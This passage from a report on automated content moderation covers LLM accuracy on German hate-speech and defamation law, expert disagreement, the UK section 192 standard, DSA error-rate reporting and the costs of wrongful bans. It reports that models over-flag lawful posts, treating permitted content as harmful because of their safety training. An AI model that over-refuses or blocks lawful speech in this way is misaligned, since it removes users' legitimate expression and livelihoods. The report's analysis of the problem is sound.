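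A lawyer had also labelled a sample of 102 posts, only nine of them unlawful. GPT-4o with the tree found eight of the nine and flagged five lawful posts. With the long prompt it found all nine but flagged 22 lawful posts. Mistral Large with the tree also found eight but flagged seven lawful ones, while GPT-5 mini flagged a single post, which was lawful. Precision fell for nearly every model that used the tree, to 0.62 at best. The sample is probably harder than the main test, because it includes posts on which the two annotators had disagreed. It is also too small to show which model is best, since a 95% confidence interval for finding eight out of nine runs from about 52% to almost 100%.

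The results also call for caution because von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group and the study tested a proprietary commercial version of the method. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them. The labels also apply a slightly different rule than the tree does, because Zufall and colleagues followed the EU minimum and left out the public peace condition. Under their instructions, an annotator would have to mark the potato post as punishable, since it calls for violence against a national group. The tree would clear it, and the test would count that as a missed removal even if the tree had applied German law correctly.

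The base rate, or share of unlawful posts, was about 9% here. If it were 1%, roughly the share among the abusive tweets that Zufall and colleagues checked, Mistral's precision would fall to about 38% with the tree and about 5% with the short prompt. The tree is therefore more valuable when unlawful posts are rare, but even the best result in the table would not be precise enough for fully automatic removal in a stream of ordinary posts. Von Cossel recommends using a cheap prompt to screen everything, the tree to check what the prompt flags, and a human expert to review what remains.

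### Defamation and the GermEval competition

Platforms receive far more notices about defamation than about incitement to hatred, which is a small part of what people complain about. In 2026, detecting defamation was one of the tasks at GermEval, a competition in which research teams build systems from the same labelled posts and the organisers score them on posts the teams have not seen. According to KONVENS 2026's *Workshops, GermEval, Tutorials*, the other three tasks were to find calls to action, attacks on the democratic order and statements approving of violence.

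The defamation task covered insult, defamation and intentional defamation (§§ 185 to 187 of the German Criminal Code). *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) lists the six questions behind the task's labels. The first two are whether the post is about a living person or a specific group, and whether it is disparaging. The third is whether it states a fact or an opinion. For opinions, three more questions balance honour against free speech: whether the post is a taboo-breaking insult meant only to defame, whether it concerns a matter of public interest, and whether it goes beyond plausible criticism mainly to offend.

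For factual claims, the assessment stops at the third question, because a court would have to take evidence on whether the claim is true. The method therefore can't settle the accusation against the dentist in Lyon. A yes-or-no label doesn't show that a case was undecided. When Gnadt and colleagues could not decide a case, they labelled it not punishable, on the principle that doubt favours the accused. They note that someone using the software only to pick posts for human review could reasonably label such cases punishable instead.

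The organisers supplied 3,263 labelled tweets from a right-wing extremist network, 415 of them punishable, and kept another 577 for the final test. They scored the systems by macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for punishable posts with the F1 for lawful ones, so both classes count equally even though punishable posts are rare. A program that called every post lawful would be right 87% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.47.

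*Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the winning system, which scored 0.83. It took a majority vote of nine classifiers, each a language model trained further on the labelled tweets. The classifiers differed in the underlying model, the training method and the choice of tweets, so that they would tend to make different mistakes. Further training worked better than prompting for every model on every task. Even the largest model gained 13 points on defamation from training.

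Gnadt and colleagues relied mainly on prompting, and their best prompted system scored 0.72 on the same hidden tweets. In their own tests on the labelled tweets, it found 74% of the punishable posts, but fewer than half of the posts it flagged were punishable. They compared four openly available models, and the best setup for each missed between 26% and 57% of the punishable posts. They concluded that the models were suitable for triage but not for unsupervised moderation.

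Their most striking result was for GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model at the time. It scored 0.440 when the prompt gave only the numbers and titles of the three sections, which is lower than the program that calls everything lawful. It scored 0.716 when the researchers split the task into the six questions and added similar labelled tweets as examples. They made both changes at once, so the test can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the examples. Even so, the first score shows that a strong model can recognise the name of an offence and still apply it poorly.

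The evidence on how much law to put in a prompt is mixed. Gnadt and colleagues found that more detail usually helped and that asking the six questions separately worked best for three of their four open models. They also cite a 2025 study of § 130 by Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall, in which models did better with abstract legal knowledge than with concrete instructions. Von Cossel's long prompt helped little. Splitting the law into separate questions worked better overall in these tests, but a company would still have to try both approaches on its own model.

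The trained classifiers may do worse on other platforms or in other countries than their scores suggest. Gnadt and colleagues built a crude program that gave each tweet the label of the most similarly worded tweet in the labelled data. It scored 0.644, better than most of the smaller models. The tweets are evidently so alike that a program can often predict the label from shared vocabulary, which would not be true on a review site or in another country. Steigerwald and colleagues say that their system would need fresh validation before anyone used it on another platform or in another language or legal system. Training also works less well when examples are scarce. Their winning score on statements about violence was 0.55, even after they added artificial examples, and the training data had only 27 tweets that glorified violence.

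### Right answers with wrong reasons

A platform that removes a post as illegal in the EU has to name the legal ground and explain why it applies, so a model's correct verdict is not enough if its explanation is wrong. Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing*, tested models on both. They collected 1,143 Instagram posts by Dutch influencers, of which 592 were advertisements labelled by the influencers, 127 were hidden advertisements and 424 were ordinary posts. They deleted the advertising labels, then asked small, cheap models from Google and OpenAI to identify the advertisements and justify each answer under the Dutch Advertising Code. The code is industry self-regulation, not a statute, but applying it involves the same kind of legal reasoning.

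The verdicts were good, with F1 scores as high as 0.93, but the scores fell by more than ten points on 95 posts where the human experts had disagreed or been unsure. The explanations were much worse. Two assistants with legal training checked explanations for 60 of the posts. Across all the prompts, 29% of the explanations cited no rule, 21% cited one unclearly, 9% misinterpreted the rule they cited and nearly 3% cited rules that did not exist. A senior legal scholar who read four of the explanations compared them to the work of "a rather poorly performing first-year law student".

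Including the full text of the code in the prompt improved the explanations but did not reliably improve the verdicts. About 80% of explanations had no citation when the prompt gave only the names of the rules, compared with less than 6% when it included the text. But OpenAI's model missed more advertisements with the full text. Gui and colleagues suspect that the models recognise advertising by its style and then look for a rule to fit. If so, an influencer who disproved the explanation would not have addressed the real reason for the decision. A logic tree avoids part of this problem because the answers to its questions determine the verdict, though the model may still answer a single question for a bad reason.

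### Newer models and changing rules

Researchers have tested newer models more on websites' own rules than on laws. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on the same 2,000 posts under four sets of rules, such as those of a video game chat and a shopping review site. Each set listed what it banned and allowed everything else. The shopping site banned all insults, while the games chat banned only insults about gender. The models often failed to adjust to the different rules, especially when the rules allowed something that their safety training had taught them to treat as harmful.

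Criminal law works the same way, since anything that no statute forbids is legal. A model that wrongly treats unpleasant things as against a shop's rules will probably also wrongly treat unpleasant posts as illegal, which fits the excessive flagging that von Cossel found.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, October 2026) tested two models of a different kind, which take instructions in ordinary language but return only a choice, a probability or a score. One of them, Jev, matched or beat specialised systems in several of the five benchmarks, including some with written platform policies, and generally improved when given earlier decisions on similar posts. The other, Laya, often just flagged more or fewer posts when given such decisions, without getting better at telling good posts from bad ones. Jev's stated confidence was sometimes useful for choosing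 which posts people should review, but it did not consistently match how often Jev was right.

Neither study tested how well software judges whether a post is illegal. There appears to be no published test of the strongest late-2026 models on that task, so the results for § 130 and for defamation come from systems weaker than the best available.

### How often lawyers disagree

Every score so far treats the human label as correct, but even legally trained people can disagree about whether a post is illegal. In *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked three people with legal training whether 100 hateful English-language posts could lead to prosecution under Greek, Italian and British law. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.19 for Greek law, 0.42 for Italian law and 0.43 for British law, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what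 chance alone would produce.

Kappa can be hard to interpret. Suppose two lawyers each call 10 posts out of 100 illegal, but only five of those posts are the same. Both call those five illegal and another 85 legal, so they agree on 90 posts. They would agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa close to the British one can therefore mean that each lawyer disagrees with half of the other's findings of illegality, even though they agree on 90% of posts.

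The raw counts also show that the experts often disagreed. Under British law, 41 of the posts were open to prosecution according to at least one of the three experts, and eight according to all three. Under Greek law, the figures were 52 and four. One of the disputed posts read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two experts saw no clear racial motive in it. The third considered the political climate at the time and the reference to the wall on the US border with Mexico, and judged the post open to prosecution. The experts disagreed about how much context to consider, which the law does not always specify.

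These experts were a doctoral student in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and a graduate in European law, and they worked from English translations of the statutes. Practitioners who apply one law every day may agree much more. Zufall and colleagues asked prosecutors at a German cybercrime centre to judge 156 posts, which were invented because the prosecutors would have had to investigate any real punishable post they saw. The prosecutors agreed closely with one another. People without legal training agreed very little when they had only the text of § 130, but they did better when they answered a series of simple questions, which usually helped the models too.

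Even with those questions, the annotators agreed only modestly across the full set of 1,000 posts. On whether a post was punishable, the two lay annotators had a kappa of 0.33 with each other, and 0.43 and 0.37 with a qualified lawyer. They agreed more on whether a post attacked a protected group at all. Von Cossel's main test left out the 132 posts on which the lay annotators disagreed, which removed many of the posts that a human reviewer would also find hard. Accuracy on real complaints is likely to be lower than in this test, and for the hardest posts accuracy may mean little until a court has ruled.

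### The British standard: "reasonable grounds to infer"

Given this much disagreement, a platform needs to know how sure it must be before it acts. British law has a general answer. Section 192, in Part 11 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, applies whenever a platform has to judge whether content is illegal in order to meet its duties under the Act. The platform must treat content as illegal if, on all the relevant information reasonably available to it, two conditions hold:

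1. It has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of the offence is present, including mental elements such as intention.
2. It does not have reasonable grounds to infer that a defence may succeed.

This standard is well below the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The platform needs positive grounds for every element of the offence, but it does not have to rule out defences. If nothing suggests a defence, the platform must act, even though the speaker might have a good one that the post doesn't mention.

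The test covers only content that amounts to a relevant criminal offence, as Ofcom explains in a 2025 report on its powers. Defamation is a civil matter in England, so the test would not normally cover a review like the one of the dentist.

The same test applies to people and to software, but what counts as "reasonably available" information depends partly on the platform's size and capacity, and on whether people, automated systems or both make the judgment. The wording leaves open whether using software means a platform must consider more information or less. A small forum might argue that its filter can consider only the text of a post, while Ofcom could argue that a large platform's software can check an account's history in a fraction of a second, which no human moderator could do. When Ofcom decides whether a platform has complied with the Act, it can consider whether the platform's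 automated judgments follow the section 192 approach. If a bot generated the content, the platform must consider the state of mind of the person assumed to control the bot.

Section 192 fits a logic tree well, since it too requires every element and then allows for defences. But the yes-or-no answers inside a tree can overstate the evidence. If software is 80% sure of each of three independent elements, it answers "yes" three times and the tree classifies the post as illegal. The probability that all three elements are present is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The Act sets no percentage, but its test covers all the elements together. Von Cossel suggests replacing the yes-or-no answers with probabilities in future versions. This would work only if the probabilities were accurate, which Jev's uneven results show is hard to achieve.

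Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Annexes 9 to 11* (2026), published in July, proposed rules for judging whether a paid advertisement is a fraud. Fraud requires dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss, neither of which is visible in a picture of a product. Ofcom suggests that platforms can usually infer the intention from the act of uploading an advertisement. For dishonesty, it lists warning signs such as an account name that imitates a known brand, or a phone number shared with an account that has already posted a fraud. A platform that notices a shared phone number must still consider whether there is an innocent reason for it.

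Ofcom also distinguishes evidence of fraud from reasons to look more closely. AI-generated or celebrity images combined with a link to another site are common in fraudulent advertisements, but honest advertisers use them too. Ofcom says they can justify reviewing an advertisement sooner, but are not enough to infer fraud. A trained classifier does not make this distinction unless someone builds it in. If most advertisements with a celebrity and a link in its training data were frauds, those features will also raise an honest advertisement's fraud score, possibly enough for it to be removed.

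Software that works from written guidance also depends on the guidance being right. Ofcom had to correct its main guidance on illegal content because an annex on terrorism had left out the word "not" and so misstated a court decision. Ofcom's *Updated Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* explains that the main text stated the law correctly, so the policy did not change. A lawyer who knew the case would probably have spotted the mistake, but a language model given the faulty annex as its note on one element might have applied the reversed rule to every post it read.

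## How error rates are measured

A laboratory test uses posts that someone has already labelled lawful or unlawful. A platform has no such labels for the posts on its service, so it has to use small samples and users' complaints to estimate how often its software is wrong. EU law requires platforms to publish these estimates, but platforms have used the same name for quite different measurements.

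### What platforms must publish

Article 15(1)(e) of the DSA requires services to report on their automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Micro and small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform. Article 42(2)(c) requires very large platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language.

Each platform chose its own reporting format until the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a template. Platforms must now give the accuracy, precision and recall of each moderation system, such as a classifier. They must also describe, in up to 5,000 characters, how they calculated these figures and, where possible, how the figures vary between groups of users or types of product. Information on the accuracy of human reviewers is optional, so readers may have no human error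 rate to compare with the software's.

Very large platforms report every six months. Smaller services report once a year, and their first full-year reports using the template cover 2026 and are due by the end of February 2027.

The language figures mainly describe text and speech. A German video with English subtitles counts as German if the illegal part is in the audio and as English if it is in the subtitles. If the violation is only in the picture, the item does not count towards any language.

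### Accurate by what standard?

Neither the Act nor the template defines a correct decision. Software's decision to leave up the review of the dentist in Lyon, for example, may be correct under the site's rules but wrong under defamation law.

An invented example shows how far the results can differ. A service removes 1,000 posts under its own rule against hate speech. Expert reviewers check all of them and find that 950 broke the rule, a precision of 95%. A lawyer finds that only 150 were illegal, so precision measured against the law is 15%. Sixty users appeal and 40 get their posts back, so the service can also report that 96% of its decisions stood. If it had rejected every appeal, it could have reported 100% with the same software and posts.

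Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that EU law permits an error rate based on appeals, which is the cheapest to produce because the records already exist. Rechecking a random sample of decisions costs money every time, but the company cannot lower the measured rate by refusing appeals.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that "accuracy" should be read as precision and recall in law as well as in statistics. Each wrongful removal interferes with freedom of expression, so precision reflects how well a system respects that right. Recall reflects how well the system protects the right to non-discrimination, which is affected each time it misses a discriminatory post. The template now names both measures but still does not specify whether to calculate them against the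 law or house rules, or on which content.

### Counting what the software missed

Precision is fairly easy to estimate because a platform can have people check a random sample of its removals. Recall also depends on the content that nobody removed.

The Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, cites an old Facebook claim that its software detected 94.5% of hate speech before any user reported it. That figure covers only the hate speech Facebook acted on, so it does not measure recall. If the software found 945 posts and users reported another 55, the figure would be 94.5% whether 10 or 100,000 other hateful posts were still online.

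To estimate recall, a platform has to sample what it left up. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this on 1.7 million news comments that people had already labelled toxic or not. They built a crude filter from ten words associated with toxic comments. It removed 57,000 comments, of which about 33,000 were toxic. About 67,000 of the comments it left up, or 4.1%, were also toxic. The filter therefore caught about 33,000 of 100,000 toxic comments, a recall of 33%. Its accuracy was still nearly 95%, because most comments were harmless.

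Here the researchers knew the right answers, but a platform would have to estimate the 4.1% by labelling a sample, and rarer violations require a larger sample. To be 95% confident that its estimate is within a fifth of the true share *p*, the platform needs about 96 × (1 − *p*) / *p* labels. That is about 2,250 labels for a share of 4.1%, and about 96,000 if one post in a thousand breaks the rules. Collecting the larger sample in each of the 24 official EU languages would take 2.3 million labels. At five minutes per label, that would occupy about 200 people full time for six months, for a single type of violation.

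Stratified sampling reduces the work. A classifier first gives each remaining post a score for how likely it is to break the rules, and the platform sorts the posts into groups by score. People then label a random sample from each group, and the platform weights each result by the size of the group. Suppose a service has left up a million posts:

| Score group (invented example) | Posts | Labelled | Found to break the rules | Estimated total |
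|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 900 |
| Medium | 90,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,800 |
| High | 10,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 3,000 |

The estimate is 5,700 missed posts. If the service had correctly removed 4,300, its recall would be 4,300 out of 10,000, or 43%.

The estimate is least certain in the low group, where finding one more harmful post would add 900 posts to the total. The labels should therefore be divided in proportion to each group's size multiplied by its standard deviation, which here puts about 62% of them in the low group. Platforms do not know the standard deviations beforehand, so Wei and colleagues recommend estimating them from a small pilot sample. A poor classifier increases the number of labels needed for the same precision but does not bias the result, because people decide every label.

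In a simulation, the best version of the method needed about half as many labels as plain random sampling. On six Reddit forums, it needed 15% to 42% fewer labels. The researchers also estimated what share of the personal attacks in comments from December 2022 each forum had removed, which ranged from about 10% on r/politics to 84% on r/legaladvice. These are upper limits, because the researchers could not see the removed comments and assumed they were all personal attacks. The true share could be much lower on r/legaladvice, where moderators also remove many off-topic comments.

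Measuring recall takes far fewer labels for removal requests than for a whole platform, because the platform only has to sample the notices it rejected, and violations are more common among them than among ordinary posts. If 5% of the rejected notices were justified, about 1,800 labels would be enough to estimate that share to within a fifth of its value. Wei and colleagues suggest notices as one possible basis for the figures the DSA requires, but warn that people can report content without good reason or maliciously, so notices do not measure how much illegal content the platform has overall.

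### What successful appeals can prove

Users who appeal are not typical of everyone whose content is removed. Many wronged users never appeal, and some users appeal removals that were correct, so the share of successful appeals is a poor estimate of how often a platform is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, prove that the number of successful appeals can still give a lower bound on the number of wrongful removals.

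When a platform reverses a removal on the original evidence, it concedes that the removal was wrong under its own rule. If each reversal concerns a different removal, then the number of reversals, *R*, cannot exceed the number of wrongful removals, *F*. This holds even when some users do not appeal, because missing appeals only make *R* smaller.

Suppose a platform commits in advance to getting at most 3% of its removals wrong. It then removes 1,000,000 posts and reverses 47,000 of them on appeal. The commitment allowed 30,000 wrongful removals, so the platform has missed its target, even without counting wrongful removals that users never appealed.

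Some of the reversals may themselves have been mistakes. If a share *ε* of them were, the number of wrongful removals is at least (1 − *ε*) × 47,000. This stays above 30,000 as long as *ε* is below 1 − 30,000/47,000, or 36.2%. The platform could therefore have met its target only if it was wrong to grant more than a third of the appeals it granted.

The check does not have to wait until the appeal period ends, which can take six months under the DSA. Since later appeals can only add to the count, the target is already broken once 30,000 reversals have come in, or about 64% of the final 47,000 (again assuming they are genuine). The argument depends on four conditions:

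1. Every reversal must concern one of the million removals. A post that the platform removed in December and restored in January belongs with December's removals.
2. The platform must count each removal only once.
3. The second reviewer must apply the same rule to the same evidence. If a user produces a licence for a song on appeal, the platform may have been right to remove the video on what it knew at the time. Restoring posts out of goodwill doesn't count either.
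4. The platform must set the target before it sees the results, and must mean it for this set of removals and not as a long-run average or an aspiration.

The first condition is the easiest to break. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform's log of restored posts may mix successful appeals with bulk restorations after a software fault. They consider mismatched records the most likely explanation when the check finds a problem. The finding is still useful, because it means the platform cannot say which removals its published precision covers.

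Passing the check is weak evidence that a platform's error rate meets the target. If only 2% of removals are open to appeal, reversals cannot exceed a 3% target, however many errors the software makes. A platform can also pass by refusing more appeals. "Wrongful" here means contrary to the platform's own rule as its reviewers understand it. If the software and the reviewers both mistake a particular kind of satire for hate speech, the appeals will fail and the reversal rate will stay low.

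A similar argument gives an upper limit on recall. Suppose the same platform left up 140,000 posts and removed them only after users reported them. It missed at least 140,000 violations, so even if all of its million removals were correct, its recall was at most 1,000,000 out of 1,140,000, or 87.7%, and it could not have met a target of 95%. This limit holds only if the million includes every removal of violating content in the category. If another team removed 500,000 more posts that the count left out, the true recall could be higher than 87.7%.

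Comparing appeals with the results of a company's own audits does not show whether moderation is bad. Suppose an audit of sampled removals concludes with 97.5% confidence that at most 5% were wrong, and the platform then reverses 6%. Either the audit's upper limit was too low or one of the conditions above failed. If moderation gets worse and the audit measures the decline correctly, the audit's limit rises too, so the comparison does not trigger an alarm. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if the conditions hold, the probability of such an alarm is at most 2.5%, however bad the moderation is. They say they built this version first, before realising that it did not work.

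Outsiders cannot apply the basic check because the DSA requires platforms to disclose only what happened, not to declare an error target. The Commission's figures show that platforms reversed about 50 million decisions on appeal in two years, but this total covers all platforms, so outsiders cannot use it to check an individual one. Agarwal and colleagues propose that each platform publish the target it uses internally for a defined set of removals, along with the number of reversals. They expect platforms to set generous targets and suggest requiring them to explain any revision.

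The three authors ran no evaluation, so it is unknown how often a real platform's reversals would make it miss a realistic target. Their employer, Meta, has an interest in how regulators measure errors, but anyone can check the proof by hand. Their opposition to a single compulsory method of measuring precision suits Meta, but the published targets they call for would expose it to scrutiny.

### The figures platforms publish

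*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) found that platforms used different measures before the template took effect. Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%, while TikTok reported a "specific accuracy" of 98.6% and an "error rate" of 1.4%.

The figures don't show that Instagram makes six times as many mistakes as TikTok, although they seem to. TikTok's two numbers add up to 100%, so the second adds no information, and neither measures how much harmful content TikTok missed. If Instagram's rate is the share of all its automated removals that it later reversed, at least 8.4% of those removals were wrong. If it is the share of appealed removals that Instagram reversed, it is weak evidence of how many unappealed removals were wrong.

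The template's common labels have not solved this problem. Taken literally, YouTube's reported recall of 0.15% for the second half of 2025 means that its systems caught about one violating item in 670. The figure could also reflect an unusual set of test content, since the template lets each platform decide what to test.

Outside its DSA reports, Meta has also published claims about errors. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), updated in March, describes early tests of more advanced AI systems that would take over more of its enforcement. Meta says that in one area, adult sexual solicitation, the new systems caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and cut the rate of mistakes by "over 60%".

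This figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A 60% cut could take the error rate from 20% to 8%, or from 2% to 0.8%. Meta also does not explain whether "mistakes" means only wrongful removals or missed ones as well. Suppose human reviewers removed 1,000 posts, 10% of them wrongly. If the AI makes twice as many correct removals, 1,800 instead of 900, and only 4% of its removals are wrong, it will remove 1,875 posts, 75 of them wrongly. The error rate has fallen by 60%, but the number of wrongful removals has fallen by only a quarter, from 100 to 75.

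Meta also reports that AI reduced user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80%, and that one system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Neither figure is an error rate, because neither counts the honest accounts the systems blocked or the scams they missed. Meta says the changes it made in 2025 to reduce mistakes had "positive results", but gives no numbers.

According to the same statement, every model must meet "specific accuracy benchmarks" and consistently outperform the existing system before Meta uses it. Meta does not give the values of these benchmarks, which sound much like the targets that Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to publish. If Meta released the values along with its reversal counts, outsiders could test at least part of its claim.

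### Languages

The best-known error figure for a single language comes from an internal Facebook document of December 2020 that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, published by the EFF, report that Facebook's software for detecting terrorist content incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* reports that the software wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time, and that a Facebook spokesperson called the figure wrong.

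The two descriptions could mean either that the software deleted 77% of all peaceful Arabic posts or that 77% of the posts it flagged were innocent. The second reading, which would mean a precision of 23%, is much more likely, because the first would have left little Arabic on Facebook.

That is still very poor, but it does not prove that the software was worse in Arabic than in other languages, because precision also falls when violations are rare. If one post in a thousand is terrorist content, and the software catches 85% of it and wrongly flags only 0.3% of everything else, about 78% of its flags will be wrong. A fair comparison needs precision, recall and the base rate for each language, measured in the same way.

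The DSA only partly fills this gap. The breakdown covers official EU languages, so a platform does not have to publish an error rate for Arabic, Turkish or Russian, although many people in the EU write in them. For the smallest official languages, the samples may be too small to give a precise error rate. If a platform had only 50 automated removals in Maltese to check and 48 were correct, its measured precision would be 96%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 99.5%.

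The software probably also performs worse in some languages. York and McSherry cite a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, which found errors and bias in labelled datasets for Maghrebi Arabic, the dialects of north-west Africa, and for Kiswahili, partly because companies hired few annotators who spoke the languages. Poor labels can also distort the measurement. If the people who label the test posts misunderstand a dialect in the same way as those who labelled the training posts, the software will score well for repeating their mistakes.

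Users' behaviour adds further distortions. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) used interviews, focus groups and online surveys to study how speakers of Maghrebi Arabic experience moderation. Many use "algospeak", altered words meant to evade the software, because they believe that platforms censor them for political reasons. Many also organise mass reports to get harassing posts removed, because ordinary reporting does not work well. Algospeak lowers recall when the coded posts do break the rules, and mass reporting raises the number of notices without any increase in harmful posts.

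Meta says its newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered around 80 languages. Coverage means only that the software processes a language, and Meta gives no error rate for any of these languages.

### When the reports and the database disagree

An error rate is a fraction, so measuring it also requires counting the removals correctly. Sekwenz and colleagues compared the number of account terminations in Instagram's transparency reports with the number in the EU database of statements of reasons for the same periods.

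| Instagram report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 15,360,549 | 9,041,495 |
| Third | 17,991,379 | 12,560,641 |
| Fourth | 18,462,723 | 23,721,798 |

The database shows millions fewer than the second and third reports and millions more than the fourth, so missing entries cannot fully explain the differences. Instagram uses account "terminations" in its reports and account "restrictions" in the database, and may not be counting the same things. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, found that Instagram had no fully standardised process for reconciling the reports with the database.

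A gap this large can decide whether a platform meets a target. Suppose Instagram had reversed 500,000 of the terminations in its third report. The share of terminations that were wrong would be at least 2.8% using the report's total, or at least 4.0% using the database's total. If the target were 3% or less, Instagram would meet it only when the report's total was used.

The records are also unreliable on whether software made the decision. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier audits found a mismatch for Facebook and Instagram, which described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but recorded no fully automated actions in the database. X also reported some automation in one place and none in the other. An error rate for automated removals could not have been calculated from these database entries,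 because they gave no total number of such removals.

Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed 1.58 billion entries from eight platforms between March and October 2024 to check whether the entries had improved a year after the database opened. X still recorded 99% of its recent decisions as purely manual, with no delay between publication and removal, which is implausible for a platform that mostly reported removing synthetic media. TikTok, Facebook, Snapchat and LinkedIn recorded some content as moderated before it was published. On one day in May, TikTok filed more than 12,000 such entries, about 0.1% of its total for that day.

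Impossible dates are a small problem, but a simple automatic check would have caught them, which suggests that nobody was running one. Vague entries are far more common. On average, platforms gave the catch-all reason "scope of platform service" for 43% of their decisions in the database's first months and 41% a year later. Without knowing which rule a platform applied, a researcher cannot judge whether it applied the rule correctly.

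These audits cover the period before the common template, but the later comparison by Trujillo and colleagues still found large gaps. Tessa, Amram and colleagues propose two checks. One would automatically compare each platform's reports with its database entries, which would catch mismatched totals but not errors that appear in both. The other would compare the entries with the moderated content, using the access to platform data that Article 40 of the DSA gives regulators and approved researchers. A researcher with that access could also label a random sample of removals and estimate precision without relying on the platform's figure.

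## What a wrongful removal costs and what a delay costs

An error rate counts a wrongly deleted holiday photo the same as a wrongly deleted business account, and an insult left up for a day the same as a stolen intimate image. To set a sensible removal rule, a platform also has to know how much harm each mistake does and to whom. Evidence on wrongful removals comes mostly from individual cases and a few studies of how people behave afterwards, while evidence on delay comes mostly from measurements of how fast posts spread.

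### Lost accounts and income

Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal. Their Facebook and Instagram accounts had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged them for deletion in March 2026, citing fraud and deception. Hanson appealed and lost a week later, and Meta told her it would permanently delete all her information, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Notebookcheck adds that Meta never told her which post was the problem.

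Smaller businesses can be just as exposed. Sam Enticknap, a makeup artist in Western Australia, lost an Instagram account with 48,000 followers during the busy booking season in July 2025 and stopped getting calls, according to The Guardian's *‘No clear explanation’* (2025). Someone who loses an account, rather than a single post, also loses their followers, messages and archive. In Europe, a ban can extend to WhatsApp, which many people use to organise work and childcare.

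Some bans carry an accusation of child abuse. Athenia Rodney has run a group called JuneteenthNY for 17 years. After hackers seized her accounts, Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the FTC and wrote to Meta staff, but made no progress until the Times intervened. *This Mom’s Last Post Was a Family Walk*, in the conservative Daily Wire, describes a mother who faced a similar accusation and whose appeal failed in six minutes. Restoring an account does not repair the damage if friends or customers have already heard the accusation.

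Companies rarely disclose the cause of such errors, but Discord, a chat service, has explained one set of them. Its software compared uploads with a database of known bad material and mistook spreadsheets, chessboards and plain grey backgrounds for matches. A person was supposed to check each match, but a bug skipped that step, and Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 users over two months, according to ZURB's *Your Ban Button Is Now a Product Decision*. One of those users, a game director, lost the account he used for all his work communication.

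Human moderators make these mistakes too. In a BBC report summarised by Slashdot, a human moderator reportedly double-checked one man's ban in June 2025 and upheld it. Instagram restored the account at the end of July and told him he had done nothing wrong.

None of this shows how common wrongful bans are. Journalists pick striking cases. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans, but anyone can sign it, including people who broke the rules. Even if every signature stood for one wrongful ban, those bans would account for about 0.3% of the 18.5 million account terminations in Instagram's fourth transparency report. That would be a low error rate, but it would still mean tens of thousands of people were wrongly banned.

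Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts told the Times that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He said older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised. As with its other claims about errors, Meta did not give the error rate it was comparing against, and a lower average error rate does not restore the accounts people have already lost.

### Lawful speech that disappears

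When a platform removes news or advice, readers lose something too. Facebook's software disabled a neighbourhood news page in 2026, according to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026). *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* describes how platforms delete advice on safer drug use because they treat it as promoting drugs. People who would have read that advice are unlikely to know it existed, and they can lose more than its author does.

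The loss of war crimes videos is the hardest to measure. Witnesses post footage of attacks, and software that looks for extremist violence removes it because that is what it shows. York and McSherry cite a 2020 Human Rights Watch report which warned that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes disappears this way. Investigators can't ask a platform to preserve a video that none of them has seen. If the witness has since lost the phone or died, the deleted copy may have been the last one.

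Free-speech advocates also point out how many deleted comments are legal. The Future of Free Speech, a research project, collected Facebook and YouTube comments in Germany, France and Sweden over two weeks in 2023. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the comments that later disappeared were legal, depending on the country and platform. Tech Policy Press' *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden* warns that platforms may be deleting legal comments to avoid large fines. The figures can't establish that motive, because some users delete their own comments, page owners delete others, and a legal comment may still be spam.

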